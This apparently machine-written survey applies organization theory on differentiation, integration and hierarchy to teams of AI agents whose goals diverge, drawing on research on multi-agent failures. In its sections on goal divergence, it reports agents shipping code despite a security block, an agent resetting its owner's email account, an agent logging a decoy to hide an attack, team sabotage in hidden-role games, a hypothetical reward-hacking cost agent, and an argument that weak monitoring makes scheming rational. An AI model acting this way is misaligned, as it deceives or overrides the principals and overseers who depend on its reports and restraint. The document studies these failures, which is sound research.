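# Integration mechanisms for organizations of AI agents with divergent goals

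## Differentiation and integration: the theory and the study behind it

An integration mechanism is any arrangement meant to get specialized units to work together when they depend on one another's work but pursue different goals. Examples include a shared boss, a common record, and a person whose job is to carry information between two departments. Researchers have studied these mechanisms in business firms since the 1960s. The same coordination problem now arises among AI agents, because companies run groups of them in different roles on shared systems.

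An *AI agent* is a language model with a goal, tools and some freedom to act over many steps. Suppose a software company assigns three agents to one release of its product. One has instructions to ship features, another to keep the system secure, and a third to cut computing costs. All three can edit the same code and settings. The feature agent adds a tool that lets customers upload files, and the security agent starts scanning every upload. The cost agent finds that scanning has doubled the computing bill, so it limits the scans to one file in ten. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the company ends up with a tool that leaves most uploads unscanned, which nobody chose.

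The company is the *principal*, the person or body for whom an agent acts. The agents form an *AI organization*, a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work on a joint task or shared system. Their problem is *goal divergence*, which means that agents in one organization pursue goals that cannot all be fully achieved, whatever the cause. Goal divergence does not require bad faith, and the three agents would still conflict if each served the company as well as its role allowed.

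### Why specialized units grow apart

Every organization has to divide its work and then coordinate the parts. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg (1979), in *The Structuring of Organizations*, called these "two fundamental and opposing requirements" and illustrated them with a potter, Ms. Raku. With one assistant, she coordinates by talking. By the time seven people work in the studio, talking is no longer enough. Someone trips over a pail of glaze and breaks five pots, and a batch of hanging planters is glazed fuchsia by mistake. A group of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so seven people have 21 pairs and fifty agents have 1,225. As her firm grows, Ms. Raku appoints a studio manager, then introduces standard instructions for each step, and eventually runs whole divisions by reviewing their quarterly figures.

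Her employees get in one another's way, but they agree about what a good pot is. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School took up the harder case, in which specialists also disagree about what a good result is. Their *New Management Job: The Integrator* (1967) defined *integration* as unity of effort among the major functional specialists of a business, such as those in research, production and sales. *Differentiation*, the other half of their theory, refers to the differences between specialized units in goals, time horizon, interpersonal style and formality of structure. In the firms they studied, the departments differed roughly as follows.

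| Department | Goals | Time horizon | Interpersonal style | Formality of structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Solving scientific and technical problems | Long | Task first, though less strongly than in production | Low |
| Sales | Meeting sales targets, answering competitors, learning what customers need | Short | Relationships first | Intermediate |
| Production | Running the plant efficiently and on time | Short | Task first, even at some cost to relationships | High |

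Lawrence and Lorsch thought these differences were generally necessary for each kind of specialist to do good work. Each department deals with its own part of the outside world: research with science, sales with the market, production with the technical and economic conditions of the plant. Production units did routine work and needed detailed rules for it. Researchers had open problems to solve and did better in units with looser structures, so giving both departments the same rules would make at least one of them worse at its job.

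Something similar presumably holds for the three agents. The company could end the dispute over upload scans by instructing all three to ship safe features cheaply. But every agent would then weigh the release date and the cost when looking for vulnerabilities, and the company would lose much of the benefit of having a security agent.

The four dimensions do not apply equally well to AI agents. Goals carry over easily because the company writes them down. Time horizons follow from the goals, since a computing bill arrives every month while the attack that a scan would have stopped may be two years away. Formality also has a fair counterpart, because one agent may work through a fixed checklist while another has an open brief. Interpersonal style is harder to apply, because people tend fairly consistently toward either keeping good relations or getting the job done, and a role description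 may not give a language model anything so stable.

Differentiation makes integration harder because people who think differently about goals and deadlines struggle to make decisions together. Lawrence and Lorsch called the two needs "essentially antagonistic", meaning that a firm can usually have more of one only by giving up some of the other. Their field study suggested that some firms did better than this tradeoff implies, so the designer of an organization may not have to sacrifice departments' expertise to get them to agree.

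### The study of ten firms

The research appeared in several forms in 1967. The full account is Lawrence and Lorsch's book *Organization and Environment* (1967), which includes case studies and an appendix on method. "Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations", an article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, covers six of the firms. The *Harvard Business Review* article on integrators presents lessons for managers from all ten firms.

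Six of the ten firms made plastics, two made consumer foods and two made containers. Technology changed fastest in plastics, more slowly in foods and slowest in containers. The differences between departments were likewise large in plastics, moderate in foods and slight in containers.

The researchers gathered their data through questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations, which summarized the *Administrative Science Quarterly* article. They compared sales, production, and research and development within each company. Their measures of structural formality were how much a department relied on formal rules, how many subordinates the average manager had, how often and how specifically superiors reviewed the performance of departments and individuals, and how many levels the hierarchy had. They assessed goals, time horizon and interpersonal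 style from what managers attended to and how they dealt with colleagues. Differentiation was how much departments differed on these measures, so a firm whose departments were all equally informal would count as undifferentiated. Integration was the quality of joint work between departments, and the researchers measured performance by growth and profits.

In all three industries, integration was closely associated with performance. According to Talking About Organizations, the most economically successful firms met the requirements for both differentiation and integration. In plastics, this meant that research, sales and production kept very different outlooks but still made joint decisions. Differentiation and integration worked against each other, but a firm could still achieve both.

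Having an integrating department did not by itself make a firm well integrated. Lawrence and Lorsch found that five of the six plastics firms had what amounted to one, under various names. The best-integrated plastics firm was among the five, but a feature so common can hardly explain the differences between the firms. In foods, one firm had a full department, and the other, which integrated better, relied on integrating roles scattered through the company. In containers, the better firm had no integrators and coordinated through its ordinary line of command. The other container firm had a full integrating department and a good deal of trouble, and Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that the department was redundant and got in the way.

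That last inference is weaker than it sounds because it compares only two firms, and the coordination trouble may have come first, giving the company a reason to set up a coordination department. It is easier to accept the general lesson that a firm's coordination mechanisms should be as elaborate as the differences between its departments require, and no more so. This is an early statement of what management scholars call *contingency theory*, the view that the best structure depends on the conditions an organization faces. For the software company, it means that three agents with nearly the same instructions may need only a few rules, and that making their roles more distinct increases the work of coordinating them.

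### How units depend on one another

Differences between units matter only where their work connects. *Interdependence* is how much, and in what way, one unit's work depends on another's. The standard classification comes from the sociologist James D. Thompson's book *Organizations in Action*, also published in 1967.

In *pooled* interdependence each unit contributes to the whole, and the whole suffers if any of them fails, but the units do not deal with each other directly. The three agents are interdependent in this way when they draw on one computing budget. In *sequential* interdependence one unit's output is the next one's input, as when the security agent can review a feature only after the feature agent has written it. In *reciprocal* interdependence each unit's output feeds back into the other's work, as happened with the upload tool. The feature changed what the security agent had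 to protect, the scan changed what the cost agent had to pay for, and the cut in scanning changed whether the feature was safe to ship.

Each form of interdependence suits a different kind of coordination. Kamps and Pólos (1999), whose *Reducing Uncertainty* attempts to restate Thompson's theory in formal logic, list the three forms beside his three kinds of coordination: standardization, plan and mutual adjustment. Pooled work needs only common rules, such as a spending cap for each agent. Sequential work needs a schedule. Reciprocal work needs the parties to keep adjusting to each other, which takes the most communication and is the hardest to plan in advance.

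Because mutual adjustment takes a lot of effort, Thompson expected organizations to draw their internal boundaries to reduce the need for it. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organizations first put reciprocally interdependent positions together in a small group with some autonomy. They then do the same for sequentially interdependent positions, and only after that do they group similar positions to apply common rules. Some interdependence always crosses the resulting boundaries. Thompson predicted that organizations would use liaison positions to link groups to the rule-maker when rules cover several groups, committees for sequential work that still crosses group boundaries, and task forces or project groups for reciprocal work that does.

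Thompson's propositions are conceptual, as Miner points out in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, whereas March and Simon's earlier book *Organizations* built on the empirical research of its time. His typology therefore lacks the kind of evidence behind the plastics result, but it can still help diagnose problems. If a company's agents are undoing each other's changes, for example, the company can check whether it is relying on a rule or a schedule to coordinate work that passes back and forth between them.

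In Mintzberg's account, mutual adjustment works for simple tasks and is necessary for very uncertain ones. Two people in a canoe coordinate this way. The first moon landing also depended on it, despite all the plans and supervisors, because nobody could know at the outset exactly what the work would require. Organizations use most of their formal mechanisms for tasks between these extremes.

### From rules to matrix structures

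Jay Galbraith, an organization theorist, turned these ideas into a list of mechanisms ordered by the resources they require. According to Daft and Lengel (1986), Galbraith in 1973 explained several earlier studies, including Lawrence and Lorsch's, with one idea, that organizations process information to reduce uncertainty. The more uncertain the work, the more information people must exchange while doing it, and the more resources an organization must devote to mechanisms for exchanging it.

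Rules are the mechanism that takes the least effort. A rule, such as one requiring a scan of every upload, settles a class of cases in advance so that nobody has to discuss them. Cases that no rule covers go up the hierarchy to a boss whom the parties share, which works while such cases are few. Lawrence and Lorsch observed that in industries with fast technical change, the top of the organization faced too many crucial decisions to handle them all, and even a very able general manager could not do the integrating alone.

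At that point organizations add connections that run sideways between units. Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, summarizes Galbraith's arrangement of these as a rough continuum of growing elaboration and formality:

- A *liaison* position carries information between two units and has no power to decide.
- Task forces and standing committees bring members of several units together, for one problem or permanently.
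- An *integrator*, or integrating manager, has the job of reaching joint decisions across units.
- A *matrix* structure makes two or more managers jointly responsible for certain decisions, so that one employee may answer to both a head of engineering and a head of product.

Mechanisms further down the list are more burdensome, for different reasons. A liaison takes up one person's time, and a committee takes up several people's. A matrix gives up unity of command, the principle that everyone should have exactly one boss, so anyone who reports to two departments has to deal with the conflict between them every day. In Mintzberg's summary, liaisons, task forces and committees connect units so that they can share information, whereas integrating managers also get some limited formal authority over those units' decisions. Many of the integrators Lawrence and Lorsch interviewed would have disputed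 that they had even that much authority, and complained of having to rely on persuasion.

Galbraith's ordering reflects the resources each mechanism uses in human organizations, mainly salaries and hours in meetings. An AI agent that relays messages between two others uses some computing time and can run continuously. Liaison may therefore take relatively few resources among AI agents, and the ordering could change in other places too. The research on human firms doesn't settle whether it does.

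More communication does not always solve the problem. Daft and Lengel distinguish uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from equivocality, in which the situation itself is unclear. They argue that a major problem for managers is lack of clarity, not lack of data. The three agents could share all their log files and still disagree, because the logs don't show how much safety the company wants to pay for.

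### How strong the evidence is

Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten firms, and plastics was the only industry in which they could compare more than two. Their results are also correlations. Departments that work well together may raise profits, but it is just as plausible that profits improve relations between departments, since a growing firm can pay for both a new laboratory instrument and a new production line, while a shrinking one has to choose. The reliance on executives' own accounts makes this problem worse, because people in a successful company probably describe their colleagues more kindly.

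An organization's structure may also influence which environment it operates in. Firms in fast-changing industries tend to have looser structures, and the usual explanation is that they adapted to the industry. Mintzberg remarks that loosely structured organizations also seek out dynamic environments, where they can outmaneuver bureaucracies.

Critics have also questioned how Lawrence and Lorsch measured the environment. Managers rated the uncertainty of their surroundings on a questionnaire, and the theory depends on those ratings reflecting actual conditions. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973), in *On the Measurement of the Environment*, compared the scale with objective measures of volatility and found no significant correlation. Snyder and Glueck (1982) used industry analysts' evaluations instead and found positive correlations with perceived uncertainty, so the result seems to depend a good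 deal on the measure chosen for comparison. McIver, Shimizu and Kim (2008) reviewed 77 empirical studies from two decades and found scholars still confused about what environmental uncertainty is and how to measure it.

These doubts are most serious for the claim that a given environment requires a given amount of differentiation, because that claim compares industries and depends on the measure of uncertainty. They matter less for the comparison among the six plastics firms, which shared an industry and so had roughly the same environment. The more successful of those firms combined differentiation with integration better than the rest.

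Some later evidence is consistent with the idea that differentiation improves performance when integration accompanies it. Mintzberg describes a study by Pradip Khandwalla in which no single structural feature correlated significantly with performance. When Khandwalla divided the firms into high and low performers, eleven relationships between structural features held only among the high performers, eight held in both groups, and two held only among the low performers. The successful firms seem to have differed from the others more in how well their features fitted together than in any single feature.

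*A Model of Organizational Integration, Implementation Effort, and Performance*, a later article in *Organization Science*, calls integration ill-defined in the literature and its effects poorly understood. It proposes defining integration as the extent to which distinct and interdependent components constitute a unified whole. A firm could score well on that definition because one executive decides everything. The older phrase, "unity of effort", also requires the specialists to work toward the same ends. The older sense is more useful for AI organizations, where connecting agents to one system is fairly easy but getting them to stop undoing one another's work is much harder.

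The 1967 study is a good source of concepts and a plausible guide to what goes wrong between specialists, but it offers little evidence for any particular remedy, and all of its subjects were people.

### Information, authority and motive

That last limitation calls for a way of sorting remedies that Galbraith's list does not provide. A remedy can work through *information* (what agents know), *authority* (what they may do or are able to do), or *motive* (what they want). A mechanism that works among people because they know about each other's work has a fair chance of working among AI agents, since they can read about each other's work too. A mechanism that works because people fear for their jobs is much less certain to work among AI agents.

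The cost agent may have cut scans to one upload in ten because it had no information about why they existed. A shared log in which each agent records the reason for every change would then solve the problem by supplying that information. But if the agent had read the reason and cut the scans anyway because its instructions mention only the bill, a longer log would not help. The company could instead remove the agent's permission to change security settings, so that any such change has to go to a release manager. This works through authority, regardless of the agent's information or goals, for as long as the restriction holds. The disagreement remains, and the release manager has to deal with it.

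The company could also try to make the cost agent work toward the success of the whole release, as firms do with people. Lawrence and Lorsch report that in organizations with effective integrators, the integrators said their superiors judged them mainly on the overall performance of their products. A manager judged this way has a motive to improve the joint result, because salary, reputation and perhaps promotion depend on it. The nearest equivalent for the three agents is an instruction or a training reward that refers to the release as a whole. Writing one is easy enough, but an AI agent has no career, and experiments would be needed to find out whether the instruction would influence it as a bonus influences a product manager.

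Many familiar mechanisms draw on more than one of these. The oldest, the shared boss, hears from both departments, has the right to decide between them, and writes both department heads' performance reviews. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. In the shared boss's position, it can still hear both sides and decide between them, but there is no obvious replacement for the performance review.

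## How AI agents working together come to pursue different goals

The feature, security and cost agents work against one another because the company gave each a different job. This kind of divergence is the easiest to find, since anyone can read the instructions. Agents can also diverge because they serve different principals, run on different models, have read different things during a long run, or have acquired a goal nobody intended. The source affects which remedy will work, because a company can quickly rewrite its own agents' roles but can't change the instructions another company gave its agent.

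### Five sources of goal divergence

Roles make agents' goals diverge by narrowing what each agent works toward. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes a simulated software release in which one agent handled security and another handled the release. The security agent flagged a malicious package and marked it as blocked, but the release agent shipped the code anyway because shipping was its job and the security agent had no authority to stop it.

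When agents serve different people who disagree, the agents pursue conflicting goals. In *Trilemma* (2026), each agent represented one employee in dealings with colleagues' agents. Carol's agent openly confronted Alice's agent after concluding that it was practicing "sabotage-by-stalemate", or holding out until Carol gave in.

A single agent can also get conflicting demands from two people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents with real email accounts for two weeks in February 2026. One researcher asked an agent she did not own to keep a password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after she approved a more drastic step, it reset its email account. This protected her secret but harmed its owner's interests, because the agent lost access to its mail.

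Two agents with identical instructions may still prioritize different values if different companies trained their models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined situations in which values conflict, many of them not covered by developers' written rules for model behavior. Models from different providers had clearly different priorities, and some expressed certain values 4.5 times as often as another model did. A security agent built on one model might scan customers' private files, while the same agent built on another might hold back to protect their privacy.

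What an agent reads while it works can also change its goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct course. This is worrying for any AI organization in which one agent continues another's work. Ordinary reading may have a milder effect. If the security agent spends a week on attack reports and the feature agent on customer complaints, they may come to disagree about what makes a good release, even if the company gave both the same goal.

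An agent may also have a goal that nobody assigned. Suppose training rewarded the cost agent whenever the reported bill fell, and the agent learned to move spending into accounts that the report leaves out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) analyzes such cases with the economics of delegation, which studies principals who cannot fully observe the agents they rely on. Its central claim is that imperfect monitoring makes *scheming* rational for an agent that has a divergent goal, private information and an awareness of oversight. Scheming means deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a misaligned objective.

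That argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often agents have such goals, but there is some evidence of how they act on them. In *Even More Deception* (2026), researchers gave agents misaligned objectives in hidden-role games such as Werewolf. Agents with malevolent objectives turned to actively disrupting their own team, and those whose roles gave them more information were especially able to do so.

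Some of these sources can produce divergent goals even when nothing is wrong with any individual agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. By that definition, perfectly aligned agents can still diverge because they have different assigned roles or different principals. Differences in training and context may or may not involve misalignment. Two models may weigh privacy differently and both stay within what the company would accept, but an agent that has drifted from its assigned goal no longer serves its principal. Only an unintended goal always involves misalignment. A company could therefore test each agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still see them undo one another's work.

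### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of agent groups by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both copies were supposed to let the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

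*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any outcome in such a setting that could be better for at least one agent without being worse for another. The upload tool's rule of scanning one file in ten may be an example. Suppose most of the scanning bill comes from large video files that rarely carry malicious code. Skipping only those videos might save as much money as the rule does and leave fewer dangerous files unscanned. The security agent would do better and the cost agent no worse, so the rule would count as conflict even if no agent had ever objected to it.

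*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers' agents agree on prices. Agents with completely opposed objectives have no opportunity to cooperate, because every gain for one is a loss for another.

Silos and sabotage are kinds of behavior, so where they fit in this scheme depends on the agents' objectives. A *silo* is a unit that avoids shared work and withholds or ignores information that others need. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that built a computer game together. With two of the newer models, the agents avoided clashes mainly by each keeping to its own files. These agents shared a task, so their silos were a form of miscoordination, perhaps a mild one. Agents that form silos to protect separate goals are in conflict.

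A principal may also want its agent to withhold information. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that a negotiator serves its client faithfully by keeping the client's price limit private, whereas a compliance agent that hides a security breach fails at its job.

*Sabotage* is action meant to damage or block another agent's work. It normally counts as conflict, because agents that share an objective have little reason to sabotage each other. Anthropic observed it among agents with incompatible software migration tasks. It can also be part of collusion, if two agents agree to act against a third.

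### What the records of failure contain

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures using traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular software frameworks for running several agents together. Working with six expert annotators, they studied 150 traces closely and refined their categories until the annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then helped extend the labeling to 1,642 traces. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

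| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, withholding information |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking results incompletely or wrongly |

These are 2025 results on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares may be quite different for current systems. They are also weak evidence about goal divergence, because the agents in each system worked for one principal on a common task, and "misalignment" in the table mostly means that they lost track of one another. Withholding information, the failure closest to a silo, made up less than 1 percent of the total, which is about what one would expect when no agent could gain by it.

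Shekkizhar and colleagues studied the case that MAST leaves out, in which agents act for different principals and hold private files and instructions. They examined more than 2,500 runs of 2026 models and identified 20 failure modes. Some had nothing to do with opposed interests. For example, agents often failed to contact a colleague who held a document they needed unless the task mentioned that the colleague had it. Other failures depended on the principals' interests. In one security scenario, an agent with private instructions to cover up the source of an attack received proof of which machine the attacker had used, but still entered a decoy in the official record.

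No agent in any of these runs checked another agent's factual claim against the original source. Failing to check becomes more dangerous as goals diverge, because a negotiating opponent may make a false claim deliberately, whereas a colleague's false claim is usually a mistake. Checking only the results can also miss failures. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed information its principal wanted kept confidential. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on AI agents to label the runs, and they claim to show which failures occur, not how common each one is.

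### Whether shared problems imply shared solutions

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, connects MAST to research on human organizations. It argues that any group working toward a goal has to solve certain universal problems, whatever kind of members it has, and finds that the MAST failures sort "almost perfectly" into those problems. Mintzberg's two requirements, dividing the work and coordinating the parts, are probably the shortest list of such problems.

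This is a good reason for people who build AI organizations to read organization theory, but the match is less impressive than it sounds, because categories broad enough to describe every organization will fit nearly any failure. It would be more convincing if the theory predicted, before anyone read the traces, which failures would be common and which rare.

Even a perfect fit would not show that human solutions work for AI agents, because the same problem can have different causes. In one MAST failure, an agent ignores another agent's input. A production manager who ignores the research department creates the same kind of breakdown in the flow of information between units. The manager may expect no credit for listening, and a shared bonus could change that. The agent may ignore the input because it sits in the middle of two hundred pages of logs, in which case a bonus would probably do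 nothing, but a shorter log might solve the problem completely.

The working paper concludes that feasible solutions "remain to be discovered". Liu (2026) looked for solutions using simulated tasks and traces from real agents. Arrangements that imitate human organizations often underperformed when they added handoffs that lost information, discussion among agents that made the same mistakes, and extra checking. Arrangements built on shared state did better. Shared state is information that all the agents can inspect and that persists as they work. This evidence is limited, but it counts against assuming that a solution from human organizations will work for AI agents whenever they have the same problem.

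### Opposed goals, similar thinking

The specialists in Lawrence and Lorsch's firms differed in more than their roles. A chemist and a sales manager presumably had different educations and had spent years on different problems. But a company can differentiate AI agents that run on the same model just by giving them different prompts.

Of the four dimensions of differentiation, interpersonal style may depend more on the model than on the role. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared one leading model from each of six developers, using identical prompts that pushed against their trained values. The models differed in the kind of response they gave, such as refusing outright, complying while disavowing the answer, or offering an alternative. The pressure came from users, so it's a guess that the same habits appear between agents. If they do, copies of one model may handle disagreement in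 much the same way even when their roles differ.

Copies of one model can therefore have opposed goals and still think alike. An organization made of such copies could have the disputes that come with specialization but little of the varied judgment that makes specialists useful.

Anthropic found that copies of the same model often made the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model all started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

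Conformity can be especially harmful when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests. The tactic might have worked if only one agent had thought of it. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was conflict because each agent wanted its own jobs accepted, but the agents' similarity made it much worse.

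Similarity could in principle help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game in which they could communicate. They settled on the same strategy, but they all betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced their overall rewards.

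Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and often run on different models. Mixing models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

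The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

By a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on different models about 2.2. In a simulated prediction market, ten honest copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent alone.

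Opposed goals change this pattern but don't necessarily add independent judgment. Some agents in the same market had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest agents. An agent must judge which answer is right before it can deliberately bet against it, so the two sides probably drew on much the same knowledge.

Assigning roles to agents can add some variety, depending on what each role tells the agent to do. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert working from the same evidence. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, so the two roles were nearly redundant. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.52 overall and fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two of the harder question sets. For the software company, telling the security agent to look for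 faults may therefore be more useful than telling it that it is an expert.

The evidence for correlated errors also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared models from different developers on four optimization problems. On three of them, the correlations between the models' scores ranged from −0.45 to 0.18. Only the fourth showed clear positive correlations, of 0.38 to 0.50. This may be because forecasts and factual answers draw heavily on training text the models share, whereas optimization results depend heavily on which solutions a model happens to try. Mixing models may be well worth the effort for optimization.

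Conversation can remove the differences of opinion that agents start with. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) paired each group discussion with a run in which the same agents worked alone. The groups lost more diversity of opinion than the agents working alone did, and they ended up more extreme instead of settling on a compromise. In 53 runs, every agent that held a position finished on the same side. Using different models cannot fully prevent this, because part of the loss comes from how the agents communicate. If the company wants an independent opinion from its security agent, it may need to ask before that agent reads what the others have written.

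## Managers and hierarchy: how much to centralize decisions

The security agent and the cost agent disagree about how many uploads to scan, and neither has authority over the other. The simplest remedy is a shared boss to whom they pass *exceptions*, the cases that no rule covers. The boss weighs the cost of scanning against the risk of an attack and makes a decision that binds both agents, so this can work even if they never agree.

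Referring disputes to a manager works only while exceptions are few. Suppose a release manager can settle 20 disputes a day and every pair of agents produces one dispute a day. Three agents make three pairs, which the manager can easily handle. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so the manager falls one dispute further behind each day. Work then waits for a decision, or agents stop asking and act on their own judgment. At this point, Galbraith's list moves from hierarchy to sideways links.

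Another layer of managers can postpone the problem. If the company splits the seven agents into a group of three and a group of four, each with its own manager, nine of the 21 pairs fall inside a group and only 12 disputes a day reach the top. The number falls further if the agents that clash most often share a manager. But the top manager relies on summaries from the managers below, who may leave out important details.

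### How an orchestrator runs a team

In AI organizations, an orchestrator usually acts as the manager. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this arrangement in their products, according to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). It suits current models fairly well. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

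For the software release, the orchestrator would read the company's request and write a plan that lists the tasks in order. It would then assign the upload tool to the feature agent, with instructions and some background. The feature agent does the work and reports back. The orchestrator compares the report with the plan and either sends the work back or gives the next task to the security agent. If something unexpected happens, it revises the plan. Once every task is complete, it combines the results into one release.

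*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system that works roughly this way. Its agents pass tasks down a tree and pass results back up for review. Its success rate on PRDBench, a benchmark of whole software projects, was 84.67%, at least 15 percentage points higher than that of the systems it was compared with.

The orchestrator can make mistakes at every step. It may split up work that one agent should do in a single pass. It may tell the cost agent to save money without explaining why uploads are scanned. If it reads only the agents' reports, it could see "upload scanning configured" and miss that nine files in ten go unscanned.

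When a central agent fixes assignments in advance, one slow agent can also hold up everyone else. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares agent teams with networks of computers, which have the same weakness. But centralization helps by letting only one agent at a time change a shared resource. In the paper's experiments, teams of up to five agents that divided coding tasks among themselves made conflicting changes and communicated heavily.

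An orchestrator can read a report in seconds, so it has a different limit from a human manager. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) point out in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* that a lone manager must track every worker's state and abilities, the order of the tasks and all the incoming reports. As the team grows, the manager must consider more text for each decision.

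Ji and colleagues' system, ORCH, adds two kinds of middle managers, based on Thompson's forms of interdependence. A "horizontal" manager divides pooled work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different parts of a forest for a fire. A "vertical" manager handles sequential work, so it sends helicopters with firefighters only after the drones have found the fire. They tested ORCH on 25 simulated wildfire missions with eight language models and up to 50 agents. Hierarchies designed by people scored 64% higher on average than four earlier systems.

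### Experiments that vary the structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In centralized teams, agents communicated only with an orchestrator. In decentralized teams, all agents could debate with one another. In independent teams, agents never communicated, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, so every message used computation that a single agent could have used for the task.

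The table gives each team's average score relative to a single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp-Plus) | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
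| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third examines operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft can't be divided this way, and a single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything the task required.

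The degree of centralization mattered much less than the task. The centralized and decentralized results differ by at most about nine percentage points in every row, whereas the centralized result differs by 131 points between finance and Minecraft. Averaged over all six benchmarks, decentralized teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6%, centralized teams 46.3% and independent agents 37.0%. Within a team, being able to communicate seems to have mattered more than having a manager.

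An orchestrator may still help by catching mistakes. The study estimated from records of the agents' work that errors multiplied 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold in centralized teams, compared with a single agent. However, these figures did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination, and teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

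The most robust finding was that adding agents brought little benefit once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone. This may matter more for newer models, which can do more alone. In October 2026, Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and scores differed significantly between teams and single agents in only one of the four settings.

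In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) varied how much agents could decide for themselves on invented business tasks. Eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini worked under four arrangements, and another model scored their answers from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How agents got their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Took turns in a fixed order, read all finished work, then chose a role or sat out | 0.724 |
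| Coordinator | One agent assigned roles to the rest, who worked in parallel | 0.640 |
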